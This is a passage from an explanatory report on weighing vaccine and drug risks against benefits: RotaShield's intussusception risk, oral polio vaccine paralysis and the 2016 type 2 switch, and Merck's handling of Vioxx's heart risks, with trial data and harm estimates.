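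| Comparison of infants in 19 states | 4,670 to 9,474 |
| Records of ten health care organisations | 11,073 |
| Hospital admissions in 20 states | 13,500 to 31,500 |
| Expert panel's conclusion | about 10,000 (range 5,000 to 12,000) |

The researchers who studied hospital admissions suggested that RotaShield might only bring forward cases that would have happened anyway. If so, cases should have become rarer a few weeks after vaccination. The panel called the idea intriguing but unproven, and later follow-up of the infants in the health care organisations was evidence against it.

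National admissions were a poor test in any case, because only 12.8 percent of infants had received the vaccine. About 51 per 100,000 infants normally developed intussusception each year. At 1 extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, RotaShield would have added about 1.3 cases per 100,000 infants in the whole population. Ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide this increase of about 2.5 percent.

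### The balance in a rich country and a poor one

The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* later gave an illustrative estimate of what would have happened if RotaShield had stayed on the American market. It assumed that 3 million of the 4 million infants born each year would receive the vaccine, that the vaccine was 90 percent effective, and that it caused one case of intussusception per 7,000 infants. Deaths would have fallen from 30 a year to about 15, including 5 or 6 caused by the vaccine. Severe illnesses would have fallen from 55,000 to 18,300.

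So even in the United States, the vaccine would probably have saved more children than it killed. But the margin was narrow, and in 1999 officials did not yet have the lower estimates of risk. The same calculation for a poor country gives a far larger benefit.

Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, wrote of countries where 1 child in 200 died of rotavirus. Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata (2001), in *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine*, cited an economic analysis that assumed a vaccine would be 60 percent effective in a poor country. Intussusception is also deadlier where surgery is hard to reach. The National Academies put the American death rate at 1.3 percent of cases, while Irene Pérez-Schael, a Venezuelan rotavirus researcher, used 25 percent as a worst case. With the expert panel's estimate of risk, vaccinating a million infants in each country would have these results:

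| Per million vaccinated infants | United States | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without vaccine | 7.5 | 5,000 |
| Rotavirus deaths prevented | 6.8 | 3,000 |
| Extra cases of intussusception | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths from those cases | 1.3 | 25 |
| Net lives saved | about 5 | about 2,975 |

The American result depends heavily on the risk estimate. Suppose that RotaShield caused intussusception in 1 of every 2,500 vaccinated infants, the worst of CDC's initial figures, and that rotavirus killed only 20 American children a year, as the agency estimated in July 1999. Each million vaccinations would then prevent 4.5 deaths and cause 5.2. In the poor country, the same risk would mean about 100 deaths per million vaccinations, but the vaccine would still prevent 3,000 deaths from rotavirus.

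American officials had reasons beyond the number of deaths. Doctors could treat most rotavirus infections by replacing lost fluids, whereas intussusception often meant surgery on a baby who had been healthy. Thomas Saari, a Wisconsin paediatrician, told the 2001 workshop that rural areas might not have the specialists needed to treat intussusception. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* notes that many people also judge a death caused by an intervention more harshly than one caused by a failure to intervene. However, it adds that some evidence suggests people may regret a disease they could have prevented just as much as a side effect.

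Parents might also have lost confidence in other vaccines. This concern is legitimate but hard to quantify, and the harm from acting on it fell on the infants who later caught rotavirus. Umesh Parashar, a CDC epidemiologist, said that Americans had not considered the risk acceptable.

### Why poor countries did not use it

When American advisers withdrew the recommendation, they acknowledged that their decision might not suit places with far more rotavirus disease, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. Participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2000 agreed that research on rotavirus vaccines urgently needed to continue and that stopping it would be unethical.

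Weijer went further, calling it "imperialistic to transfer this standard of care" to countries where so many children died of the disease (quoted in VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, 2006). In his worst case, RotaShield would cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year worldwide, while rotavirus was killing about 600,000 children. Pérez-Schael, whose letter appeared alongside that of Walker and colleagues, complained that Latin American politicians and health officials did not recognise that inaction also did harm. She wanted developing countries to do their own calculations and test the vaccine themselves.

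The main scientific obstacle was that nobody had tested RotaShield's effectiveness in Africa or Asia. Oral vaccines often work less well there, and an earlier rotavirus vaccine had already given disappointing results. This uncertainty was a good reason to run a trial but a weak reason to abandon the vaccine, because at the death rates in the table, even a much less effective vaccine could have done more good than harm. In the poor country, it would have had to prevent only 0.5 percent of rotavirus deaths to save as many children as it killed. Even if it caused intussusception in 1 infant per 2,500 and 54 percent of those affected died, the highest fatality rate WHO's reviewers had found anywhere, it would have had to prevent only about 4 percent.

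Cost was a more serious obstacle because a health ministry could spend the same money on other ways to save children. In January 1999, six months before the suspension, MIT Technology Review's *Science Triumphs, Market Fails* warned that poor countries might have to wait many years for the vaccine. Some critics opposed trials there, arguing that the families who took the risk would never be able to afford the vaccine. Politics was also an obstacle, since a health minister would have had to defend giving children a vaccine that Americans had rejected for their own. After Wyeth stopped making RotaShield, ministers could no longer choose it.

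*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the American withdrawal prudent but argues that failing to test and use RotaShield elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths over the following decade. That is possible but probably too high. Between 1999 and 2006, rotavirus killed about 3.2 million children by the workshop's estimate of 452,000 deaths a year, or 4.2 million by CDC's estimate of 600,000. If RotaShield had been 60 percent effective and had reached a quarter of these children, it would have prevented roughly 475,000 to 630,000 deaths. At that effectiveness, preventing 2 million deaths in those seven years would have required vaccinating at least four-fifths of the children at risk from the start, and no new vaccine has come close to that in the poorest countries.

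*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012) observes that people regularly cite RotaShield as proof that American vaccine monitoring works. The monitoring worked in that officials found a risk of about 1 in 10,000 within a year of licensing. CDC compared suspending the vaccine to removing the pump handle in Broad Street, London, after the doctor John Snow traced cholera cases to the pump's water in 1854. That comparison is too favorable to the suspension, because Londoners could fetch clean water from another pump, while children in poor countries had no other rotavirus vaccine.

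### Rotarix and RotaTeq

Merck's RotaTeq and GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix reached the market in 2006 as replacements for RotaShield. The main RotaTeq trial included more than 69,000 infants in 11 countries, and the main Rotarix trial included 63,000 in Finland and Latin America. RotaTeq prevented 98 percent of severe rotavirus cases and Rotarix 85 percent. Neither trial found an increased risk of intussusception.

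The trials had to be this large to rule out a danger like RotaShield's, but they could easily miss a smaller one. Each trial vaccinated roughly 30,000 infants, so a vaccine that caused 2 extra cases per 100,000 would, on average, cause fewer than one extra case per trial.

Doctors later found such a risk. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants across the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil. The upper figure is close to the expert panel's lowest estimate for RotaShield, about 8 per 100,000. Health authorities kept the new vaccines in use, which suggests they had become more willing to accept a small known risk once they could see the benefit. *Epidemiology of intussusception among infants in Ethiopia, 2013-2016* reports that researchers found no increase in intussusception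 in the week after either dose of Rotarix in seven sub-Saharan African countries.

The balance in poorer countries still strongly favours vaccination. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* modelled 135 low-income and middle-income countries, where about 194,000 young children a year would die of rotavirus without a vaccine. Vaccination would prevent roughly 35,000 to 80,000 of these deaths (18 to 41 percent) and, in the main scenario, cause at most 213 deaths from intussusception.

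The new vaccines did not reach the poorest children quickly either. Merck had limited its main trial to countries where it was confident that doctors could detect and treat every case of intussusception. This protected the infants in the trial but delayed evidence from the places with the most to gain. In 2006, researchers did not expect results from Africa and Asia until 2009. Merck charged $180 for a full course in the United States. Many officials in poor countries knew that diarrhoea was killing children but had never heard of rotavirus.

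### How oral polio vaccine can paralyse

Salk's polio vaccine, which Cutter had failed to make safely, contains killed virus. The oral vaccine that Albert Sabin developed a few years later contains live but weakened poliovirus. The weakened virus multiplies in the recipient's intestine and produces immunity there, so the vaccine is good at stopping polio from spreading. It is also cheap, and volunteers can give it as drops.

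The weakened virus in oral polio vaccine mutates as it multiplies and occasionally regains the ability to attack the nervous system. It can then paralyse the recipient or someone in close contact with them. CDC put the rate of this paralysis at 1 case per 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, far below RotaShield's rate of intussusception. But the paralysis is often permanent, whereas prompt treatment usually cures intussusception.

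If many people in an area are unvaccinated, the vaccine virus can keep spreading and changing until it causes outbreaks like those of wild polio. Laboratories can estimate how long it has been spreading by counting changes in one section of its genetic code. That section changes by about 1.1 percent a year, or 10 chemical units, according to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, so 20 changes suggest about two years of spread. Scientists call a type 1 or type 3 virus vaccine-derived once it has at least 10 changes, and a type 2 virus once it has at least 6.

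The United States used mainly oral vaccine from the 1960s, when its risk of causing paralysis was tiny compared with the danger of wild polio. The last American outbreak of wild polio was in 1979. After that, the vaccine itself caused nearly all the country's remaining cases, about eight a year. It still protected against virus brought in from abroad, but killed vaccine could do that without paralysing anyone. American doctors began to replace oral vaccine in 1997 and used only killed vaccine from 2000. The rate of paralysis per dose had hardly changed, but oral vaccine had lost almost all its advantage over killed vaccine.

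Countries where wild polio was still spreading had stronger reasons to use oral vaccine. Killed vaccine protects the recipient from paralysis but does less to stop the virus from multiplying in the intestine and infecting others. It also cost more and required trained staff to inject it. *Immunity and field efficacy of type 2-containing polio vaccines* cites low cost and ease of use as the reasons the eradication campaign preferred oral vaccine. Accepting a few cases of paralysis from the vaccine was reasonable if the alternative was many more cases of wild polio. Regulators similarly weighed risks and benefits by age when some COVID-19 vaccines turned out to carry rare risks.

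### The removal of type 2 in 2016

Most oral vaccine protected against all three types of poliovirus, but by 2015 its type 2 component had become hard to justify. Wild type 2 polio was last detected in 1999 and no longer existed. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reports that type 2 vaccine virus accounted for more than 97 percent of the 686 paralytic cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks since 2006. The type 2 component was therefore paralysing around 70 children a year.

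Between 17 April and 1 May 2016, every country that used the three-type oral vaccine replaced it with one containing only types 1 and 3. They had to act together because type 2 vaccine virus from one country could spread among unprotected children in another. *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* estimates that health workers had been giving about 2 billion doses of the old vaccine a year. The plan also called for at least one dose of killed vaccine to protect children from paralysis if type 2 returned.

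The danger was foreseeable because children born after the switch would have no intestinal immunity to type 2, so any vaccine virus still spreading could infect more of them each year. *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation* described this decline in immunity at the time of the switch. A shortage of killed vaccine then left millions of children without even the planned dose. Outbreaks followed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Horn of Africa in 2017 and 2018, and later in many other countries.

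Live type 2 vaccine was the best way to stop an outbreak, but wherever too few children received it, it could start another. One alternative was to take killed vaccine from house to house, as health workers did in Sokoto State, Nigeria, in November 2022. Biya, Manu and colleagues (2023) point out in *House-to-House Campaign Administration of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* that this vaccine cannot cause paralysis or spread from person to person. In 2021 countries also began using a redesigned oral vaccine whose type 2 virus is much less likely to regain its strength.

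In 2024, an evaluation for the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership behind the switch, concluded that the switch had failed. By then, type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,000 children, or nearly 400 a year, compared with about 70 a year before 2016. This comparison slightly overstates the harm of the switch, because it omits the recipients and close contacts whom routine type 2 vaccine would have paralysed directly. But the outbreaks were much worse than the planners had expected. They were right that type 2 vaccine did more harm than good in a well-vaccinated population, but they also withdrew it from places where too many children were still unprotected.

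The initiative later moved its target for ending type 2 outbreaks to the end of 2029, and the work is still unfinished in 2026. Many countries still give the oral vaccine against types 1 and 3. The initiative plans to eventually stop all routine use of oral vaccine, and it will face the same danger then if immunity is too low.

### Harm to people who did not take the vaccine

A child given oral polio vaccine sheds live, weakened virus in stool for several weeks. Someone who changes the child's nappy, or drinks water contaminated with sewage, can swallow the virus. This often immunises them as well, but in rare cases the virus paralyses an unvaccinated contact, or someone whose immune system is too weak to control it.

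Dominick Tenuto of New York caught polio in 1979 from his baby daughter, who had recently received oral vaccine. The disease paralysed him, and thirty years later a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay him $22.5 million. In 2022 a type 2 vaccine-derived virus paralysed an unvaccinated young man in Rockland County, New York. American doctors had stopped using oral vaccine 22 years earlier, so the virus must have come from another country's vaccine.

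Cutter's vaccine had also harmed more contacts than recipients, but only because the company had failed to kill the virus. Oral vaccine can harm contacts even when it is made correctly. Warning a vaccinated child's parents about this risk does not obtain consent from everyone the child might infect.

Refusing vaccination also puts others at risk, since an unvaccinated child can catch wild polio and pass it on. Either choice parents make affects other people, so governments have to weigh the risk for the whole population. The reciprocity argument for compensation applies to paralysed contacts as well as to vaccine recipients. Many children caught in vaccine-derived outbreaks had never been offered the vaccine.

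The American compensation law of 1986 normally covers only people who received a vaccine, but it also covers anyone who catches polio, directly or indirectly, from a recipient of the oral vaccine. Most of the children paralysed since 2016 lived in countries with no such compensation fund.

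## Vioxx, 1999 to 2007: concealment and a divided risk-benefit judgment

Vioxx was a painkiller that the American company Merck sold from May 1999 to September 2004, mainly for arthritis. About 80 million people took it. It caused fewer bleeding ulcers than older painkillers, but it also caused heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it when a trial showed that it nearly doubled their rate. The balance of risk and benefit differed from one patient to the next, whereas with RotaShield it had depended mostly on where a child lived. Expert advisers who reviewed the evidence on Vioxx split almost evenly over whether its benefits outweighed its risks. It is clearer that Merck played down the danger.

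### How Vioxx spared the stomach

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs). They block cyclooxygenase, an enzyme the body needs to make chemical messengers called prostaglandins. By the early 1990s researchers had found two forms of the enzyme. COX-1 is active all the time. It helps maintain the stomach's protective lining and helps platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, stick together. COX-2 appears mostly where tissue is inflamed, and the prostaglandins it makes cause pain and swelling.

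Ordinary NSAIDs block both COX-1 and COX-2, so they relieve pain but can also cause ulcers and bleeding. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, cited an estimate that each year these complications put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500. Rofecoxib, the active ingredient of Vioxx, blocks COX-2 but has little effect on COX-1. Drug companies expected it to relieve pain without harming the stomach.

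That reasoning left out the blood vessels. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes them clump. Vessel walls rely partly on COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which keeps platelets from clumping and widens the vessel. An ordinary NSAID reduces both thromboxane and prostacyclin. Rofecoxib reduced only prostacyclin, which could make clots more likely, and with them heart attacks and strokes.

### The VIGOR trial

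Companies won premarket approval for the first COX-2 drugs with fairly small, short trials, according to El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues (2022), in *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. Merck therefore ran a much larger trial, VIGOR, to find out whether Vioxx prevented serious stomach problems. It enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. Half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use, and half took a standard dose of naproxen. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. The trial excluded people who needed aspirin.

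Rofecoxib and naproxen relieved arthritis about equally well. Over a median of nine months, 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen had a confirmed ulcer, bleed, perforation or blockage of the stomach or upper bowel. The yearly rates were 21 and 45 per 1,000 patients, and 6 and 14 for the most dangerous events, such as severe bleeding. Treating 41 patients for a year with rofecoxib instead of naproxen would have prevented one stomach or bowel event of any kind. Kirchner, who reported this result to American family doctors in *Tips from Other Journals*, thought the choice came "down to economics" because the new drugs cost so much more.

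But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, or 7.4 and 1.5 per 1,000 patient-years. The rates for all serious clotting events were 16.7 and 7.0, according to Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study*. Death rates were similar, at 0.5 percent on rofecoxib and 0.4 percent on naproxen.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show by itself whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Naproxen interferes with platelets, somewhat as aspirin does. But to explain the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents about a quarter to a third.

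### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib could stop polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, from coming back in the large bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported the heart and circulatory problems among its 2,586 patients. The patients, whose average age was 59, took either 25 milligrams of rofecoxib or a placebo daily for up to three years.

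Forty-six patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a confirmed clotting event, which works out to rates of 15.0 and 7.8 per 1,000 patient-years. The relative risk was 1.92, and the absolute increase was about 7 events per 1,000 patients a year. There were 21 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten people died in each group. The trial's outside safety board and steering committee recommended stopping the trial, which ended on 30 September 2004, two months early. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide.

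Merck stressed that the two groups had looked alike for the first 18 months, which implied that short-term users had been safe. That inference was weak because it rested on few early events. The paper was corrected in 2006 because the statistical test behind the 18-month claim was wrong and the proper test did not clearly support it. Heart failure and related problems were already more common on rofecoxib after about five months. An independent analysis of earlier trials, published in The Lancet in December 2004, also found that the danger began within months. The researchers thought Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years sooner, Chemistry World reported.

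### What Merck left out

Three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib in the VIGOR trial were missing from the paper that Bombardier and colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000. The journal's editors learned of them in 2001, when the FDA released fuller data, but assumed that the authors had heard of them too late to include them. Lawyers suing Merck then obtained an internal memorandum dated 5 July 2000. According to *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), the memorandum showed that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also learned from a computer disk that someone had deleted other data on heart problems two days before the authors first submitted the paper.

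Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date. The paper's own figures make this a poor defence. Its stomach results covered about 2,700 patient-years in each group, but a heart attack count without the missing three covered only about 2,315. The paper therefore counted the drug's benefit over a longer period than its harm.

The omission lowered the reported relative risk of a heart attack only from 5.0 to 4.25. It was more misleading about patients who had no existing heart condition that called for aspirin. The paper reported no significant difference between the drugs in this group, based on 9 heart attacks against 4. The true count was 12 against 4, a difference that could still have arisen by chance but that few doctors would have found reassuring.

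The paper's presentation was more misleading than its arithmetic. Bombardier and colleagues gave percentages instead of numbers of heart attacks, and described the difference as a reduction in risk with naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2. They never wrote that rofecoxib might have multiplied the risk by four or five.

Someone at Merck could honestly have believed the naproxen theory in 2000. The idea predated VIGOR's bad result, as the trial's planners had expected that ordinary NSAIDs might prevent some clots, and pooled data from other trials had shown no significant difference between rofecoxib and placebo. But the theory was only one of two explanations, and Merck promoted it while spending about $100 million a year on advertising Vioxx directly to the public. The company dismissed later studies of patients' records as flawed and argued that only randomised trials could settle the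 question, but El-Malah and colleagues point out that it never started one for that purpose.

The FDA did not order one either. Coca and colleagues note that its staff wrote two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001, but the agency required only precautions on the label, which took effect in April 2002.

Merck also tested rofecoxib against placebo in two trials of people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. The published reports described the drug as "well tolerated" and listed deaths without testing whether the difference between the groups was significant. In April 2001 Merck's combined analysis had found significantly more deaths on rofecoxib, but the company did not promptly publish this result or give it to the FDA. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal reconstructed the episode in 2008 from documents released in lawsuits. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran,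 Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) summarises their findings.

Those deaths did not prove that Vioxx damaged the heart. *Cyclo-oxygenase-2 selective inhibitors and nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Moore, Derry and McQuay, 2007) noted that dementia patients on COX-2 drugs had no more clotting events than those on placebo. But the FDA could not investigate an increase in deaths that it had not heard about. Such evidence is of little use once doctors have made their decisions, and critics have since made the same complaint about late disclosures by AI companies.

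Other documents concerned who had written the research. Joseph Ross and three colleagues concluded in 2008 that Merck employees had often drafted reports of Vioxx trials, and that publishing companies hired by Merck had drafted review articles, before an academic agreed to appear as the main author. McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, gives the example of the ADVANTAGE trial, whose published report left out some of the deaths. The report's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft. "Basically, I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me," he said.

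Some of these critics, including Ross and his colleagues, had been paid consultants for people suing Merck, which is a reason to check whether they picked the most damaging of the millions of documents Merck handed over. But the July 2000 memorandum and the April 2001 analysis are genuine either way. The journal editors who criticised VIGOR were not working for a client, though they had their own reputation to protect.

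Heinley (2006) wrote on Merck's behalf, in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, that any suggestion of improper conduct was "simply false" and that the company's marketing had been balanced and accurate. He added that many patients had found no other medicine that worked. That may well be true, but it bears on whether people should have taken Vioxx, not on whether Merck had told them enough.

The evidence indicates that in 2000 Merck had good reason to suspect that Vioxx caused heart attacks, and that it concealed information that would have led others to suspect this too. Merck probably did not know at the time that the drug caused them.

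### Bleeding ulcers against heart attacks

The balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on the dose and on what patients would have taken instead. Moore and colleagues pooled trials, mostly in people with arthritis, to compare COX-2 drugs with older NSAIDs. The table sets their results beside those of VIGOR and APPROVe:

| Comparison, per 1,000 patients treated for a year | Serious stomach complications | Heart attacks, strokes and similar events |
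|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib 50 mg instead of naproxen (VIGOR) | 8 fewer | 10 more |
| Rofecoxib instead of an older NSAID (Moore and colleagues) | 6 fewer | 3 more |
| Rofecoxib 25 mg instead of placebo (APPROVe) | no benefit expected | 7 more |
| Celecoxib instead of an older NSAID (Moore and colleagues) | 12 fewer | 2 fewer |

The trials counted slightly different kinds of clotting event, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The pooled increase of 3 for rofecoxib was small enough to be due to chance, although APPROVe makes that unlikely.

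The second row looks less favourable to Vioxx once the events are weighted by how often they kill. Bombardier and colleagues' figures for the United States imply that about one in six people admitted to hospital with NSAID stomach damage died. In APPROVe, 9 of the 34 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were fatal, or about one in four. At those rates, giving 1,000 arthritis patients Vioxx instead of an older NSAID for a year would have prevented about one death and caused about one. Both death rates are imprecise, but they suggest that the average patient had little to gain.

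Few patients had average risks. In the pooled trials, rofecoxib cut serious stomach complications by about 63 percent and raised heart attacks and strokes by about 37 percent. Among 1,000 patients with a history of ulcers and healthy hearts, perhaps 40 a year would have a serious stomach complication on an older NSAID, and 4 would have a heart attack or stroke. If the trial percentages apply to everyone, switching these patients to rofecoxib would prevent about 25 stomach complications a year and cause one or two heart attacks or strokes. Among 1,000 patients with heart disease and an ordinary risk of stomach complications, perhaps 9 a year would have a stomach complication on the older drug, and 40 would have a heart attack or stroke. Switching them would prevent about 6 stomach complications and cause about 15 heart attacks or strokes.

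The stomach benefit was also less certain for some patients than in the overall result. In VIGOR, the reduction in risk was clear among patients taking steroids, but among those not taking them the relative risk was 0.7, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.2.

Patients could also protect their stomachs by taking an acid-reducing drug with an older NSAID. The trials that Moore and colleagues used for stomach complications did not give patients these drugs. If such a drug had prevented even half the serious complications of an older NSAID, rofecoxib's advantage would have shrunk from about 6 per 1,000 patients to about 1. "The thing with Vioxx is that it wasn't a better pain reliever," Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told Chemistry World. Its purpose was to spare the stomach, so a cheap drug that did the same removed most of the reason to accept a danger to the heart.

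### Comparing the other painkillers

*What do we know about communicating risk* collected studies of patients who were taking these drugs in ordinary medical care. The figures are relative risks compared with people who took none of them:

| Drug | Serious stomach bleeding (range of studies) | Heart attack and similar events (one review) |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 1.7 to 4.1 | 1.07 |
| Naproxen | 4.0 to 9.1 | 0.98 |
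| Diclofenac | 3.1 to 4.9 | 1.44 |
| Celecoxib | 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.96 |
| Rofecoxib | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.26 |

Naproxen neither harmed the heart nor noticeably protected it, which is further evidence against Merck's explanation of VIGOR. Diclofenac, an older NSAID that stayed on sale, appeared worse than Vioxx for both the stomach and the heart. These patients were not randomly assigned to a drug, so some of the differences may reflect which patients took which drug. Even so, a doctor willing to prescribe diclofenac would have struggled to explain why no patient should take Vioxx.

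Celecoxib, which Pfizer sold as Celebrex, is the most damaging comparison for Vioxx because it looks better on both risk and benefit. Still, in a polyp trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and cardiovascular deaths affected 2.3 percent of patients taking 200 milligrams of celecoxib twice a day, compared with 1 percent of those on placebo. But in PRECISION, a trial of about 24,000 arthritis patients published in 2016, moderate doses of celecoxib were no more dangerous to the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. Most of those patients stopped taking their assigned drug before the trial ended, which makes differences harder to detect.

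Celecoxib contains a sulphonamide group, and its label warns patients with certain sulphonamide allergies not to use it. Rofecoxib (Vioxx) has no such group, so it might have been a sensible choice for someone with that allergy, a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart.

### The advisers' vote

In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 outside advisers to review the COX-2 drugs. They agreed unanimously that the drugs increase the risk of dangerous clots, according to *Decisions by regulatory agencies*. They then voted that the overall balance of benefits and risks supported selling each drug, by 31 to 1 for Celebrex, 17 to 13 for Pfizer's other COX-2 drug, Bextra, and 17 to 15 for Vioxx.

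The New York Times soon reported that ten of the advisers had recently worked as consultants for the drugs' makers. They had voted 9 to 1 for both Vioxx and Bextra. Without them, the advisers would have opposed Vioxx by 14 to 8 and Bextra by 12 to 8. Money may not explain the whole difference, because companies often hire doctors who treat many arthritis patients and see what pain does to them. But the FDA should not have let such a close decision depend on people its outcome could affect. More than a third of the 22 advisers without such ties still thought Vioxx should be available.

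In April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, against the advice of a narrow majority of its advisers. Bextra had no proven advantage over other NSAIDs, and it also caused rare but severe skin reactions. Celebrex stayed on sale with a prominent warning about heart and stomach risks, and the FDA required similar warnings on older prescription NSAIDs. European regulators also acted against Bextra, and told doctors not to give the remaining COX-2 drugs to patients with established arterial disease. That July most members of a Canadian expert panel concluded that Vioxx could return to sale, but Merck never brought it back.

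Restricted distribution might have kept Vioxx available to the patients with the best balance of benefit to risk. Leanne Larson, who ran patient registries for the research company Icon, told Chemistry World that drugs such as thalidomide would probably not be available without registries, and that Merck would have benefited from having one for Vioxx. A registry would have been harder to run for a common painkiller with millions of users than for a drug that few people need. It could also have reduced heart attacks but not prevented them all, because doctors cannot reliably predict who will have one.

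Another company, Tremeau Pharmaceuticals, later tried to revive rofecoxib for people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly. Repeated bleeding damages their joints, and ordinary NSAIDs are risky for them because these drugs weaken platelets. A painkiller that does not affect platelets should therefore have an unusually good balance of benefit and risk for these patients. Tremeau planned to compare rofecoxib with placebo for 12 weeks and excluded anyone with a history of major heart disease. The trial ended after enrolling two patients, too few to test this reasoning, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Rofecoxib Efficacy and Safety Evaluation Trial in Hemophilic Arthropathy*.

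A firm can be guilty of concealment over a product that some patients could reasonably choose. A man with bad ulcers and a healthy heart might have taken Vioxx even after reading every document in Merck's files, while a woman who had already had a heart attack would probably have refused it. Merck's silence harmed her more, but it wronged them both, because each was entitled to decide on the basis of what the company knew. Merck's conduct is not excused even if the man would have chosen Vioxx anyway, but it also does not show that nobody should have had the drug.

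### How many people did Vioxx harm?

The largest estimate in circulation is 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) mention it as a possibility in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. The figure comes from multiplying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users.

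But APPROVe's patients took Vioxx for an average of 2.4 years, while many other people took it for a few weeks after an injury or an operation. If the average user took it for six months, then at APPROVe's rate of about 7 extra events per 1,000 patient-years, 80 million users would have had roughly 290,000 extra events. If they would otherwise have taken an older NSAID, Moore and colleagues' figure of about 3 per 1,000 would reduce the total to around 130,000. The true average could be longer or shorter than six months, and the total would be higher if we accounted for arthritis patients, who tend to have worse heart health than APPROVe's patients did.

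In 2005, David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, and his colleagues made a more careful estimate for the United States. They started from the number of prescriptions instead of users, and calculated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. About 20 million Americans had taken the drug, so the cruder method would have given 320,000.

McHenry attributes to Graham an estimate of up to 120,000 events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. That death toll requires about 44 percent of cases to be fatal, which was a national estimate for heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. At the fatality rate in APPROVe, about 26 percent, Graham's range of cases would imply 23,000 to 37,000 deaths. People in trials are usually healthier and more closely watched than other patients, so the true toll may lie between these estimates. No trial directly measured these deaths,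 and APPROVe found equal numbers in its two groups. Vioxx very probably killed thousands of Americans and may have killed tens of thousands, but the figures people quote are much less certain than the finding that it caused heart attacks.

### Could doctors' records have revealed the risk sooner?

The reporting system that exposed RotaShield's risk was badly suited to detecting Vioxx's. Heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would seldom have suspected a painkiller.

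In March 2026 Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether routine records from British family doctors could have done better. They found 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure between 1999 and 2004. They applied two methods to the data that had accumulated by the end of each of the first five years after the British launch.

The first method compared these patients with 10,745 similar users who had not fallen ill. Current Vioxx users had an 18 percent higher risk than those who had stopped more than six months earlier. This difference first became statistically clear after three years. The increase appeared only in people who had taken the drug continuously for more than three months, which is another reason not to assume that every user faced the same risk as the patients in APPROVe.

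The second method compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the illness with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. Permanent differences between people, such as sex or inherited risk, cannot distort this comparison. The estimated risk with Vioxx was 83 percent higher overall, with a clear signal after two years, when it was 3.9 times as high.

The two-year result is probably too high. More patients take a new drug each month, so anyone who falls ill is more likely to be taking it then than earlier, even if the drug is harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates their estimate. However, a recent Danish study used a method designed to correct for such trends and detected the risk after a year and a half.

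These researchers also knew which drug and illness to look for. A regulator searching for unknown harms would have to test thousands of combinations, and many would look alarming by chance. The records would have come too late to give the first warning, because two years after the British launch was May 2001, six months after VIGOR was published. But researchers could have used them to test Merck's explanation of VIGOR, because neither method compared Vioxx with naproxen. The FDA would then have had evidence for a stronger warning three years before APPROVe ended.

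### The trials and the $4.85 billion settlement

In August 2005, in the first Vioxx case to reach a verdict, a jury awarded Carol Ernst $253 million for the death of her husband. A Texas appeal court overturned the award in 2008 because the evidence did not show that Vioxx had killed him. Merck fought every claim separately at first. By November 2007 it had won four of five federal cases and seven of eleven state cases, according to Chemistry World.

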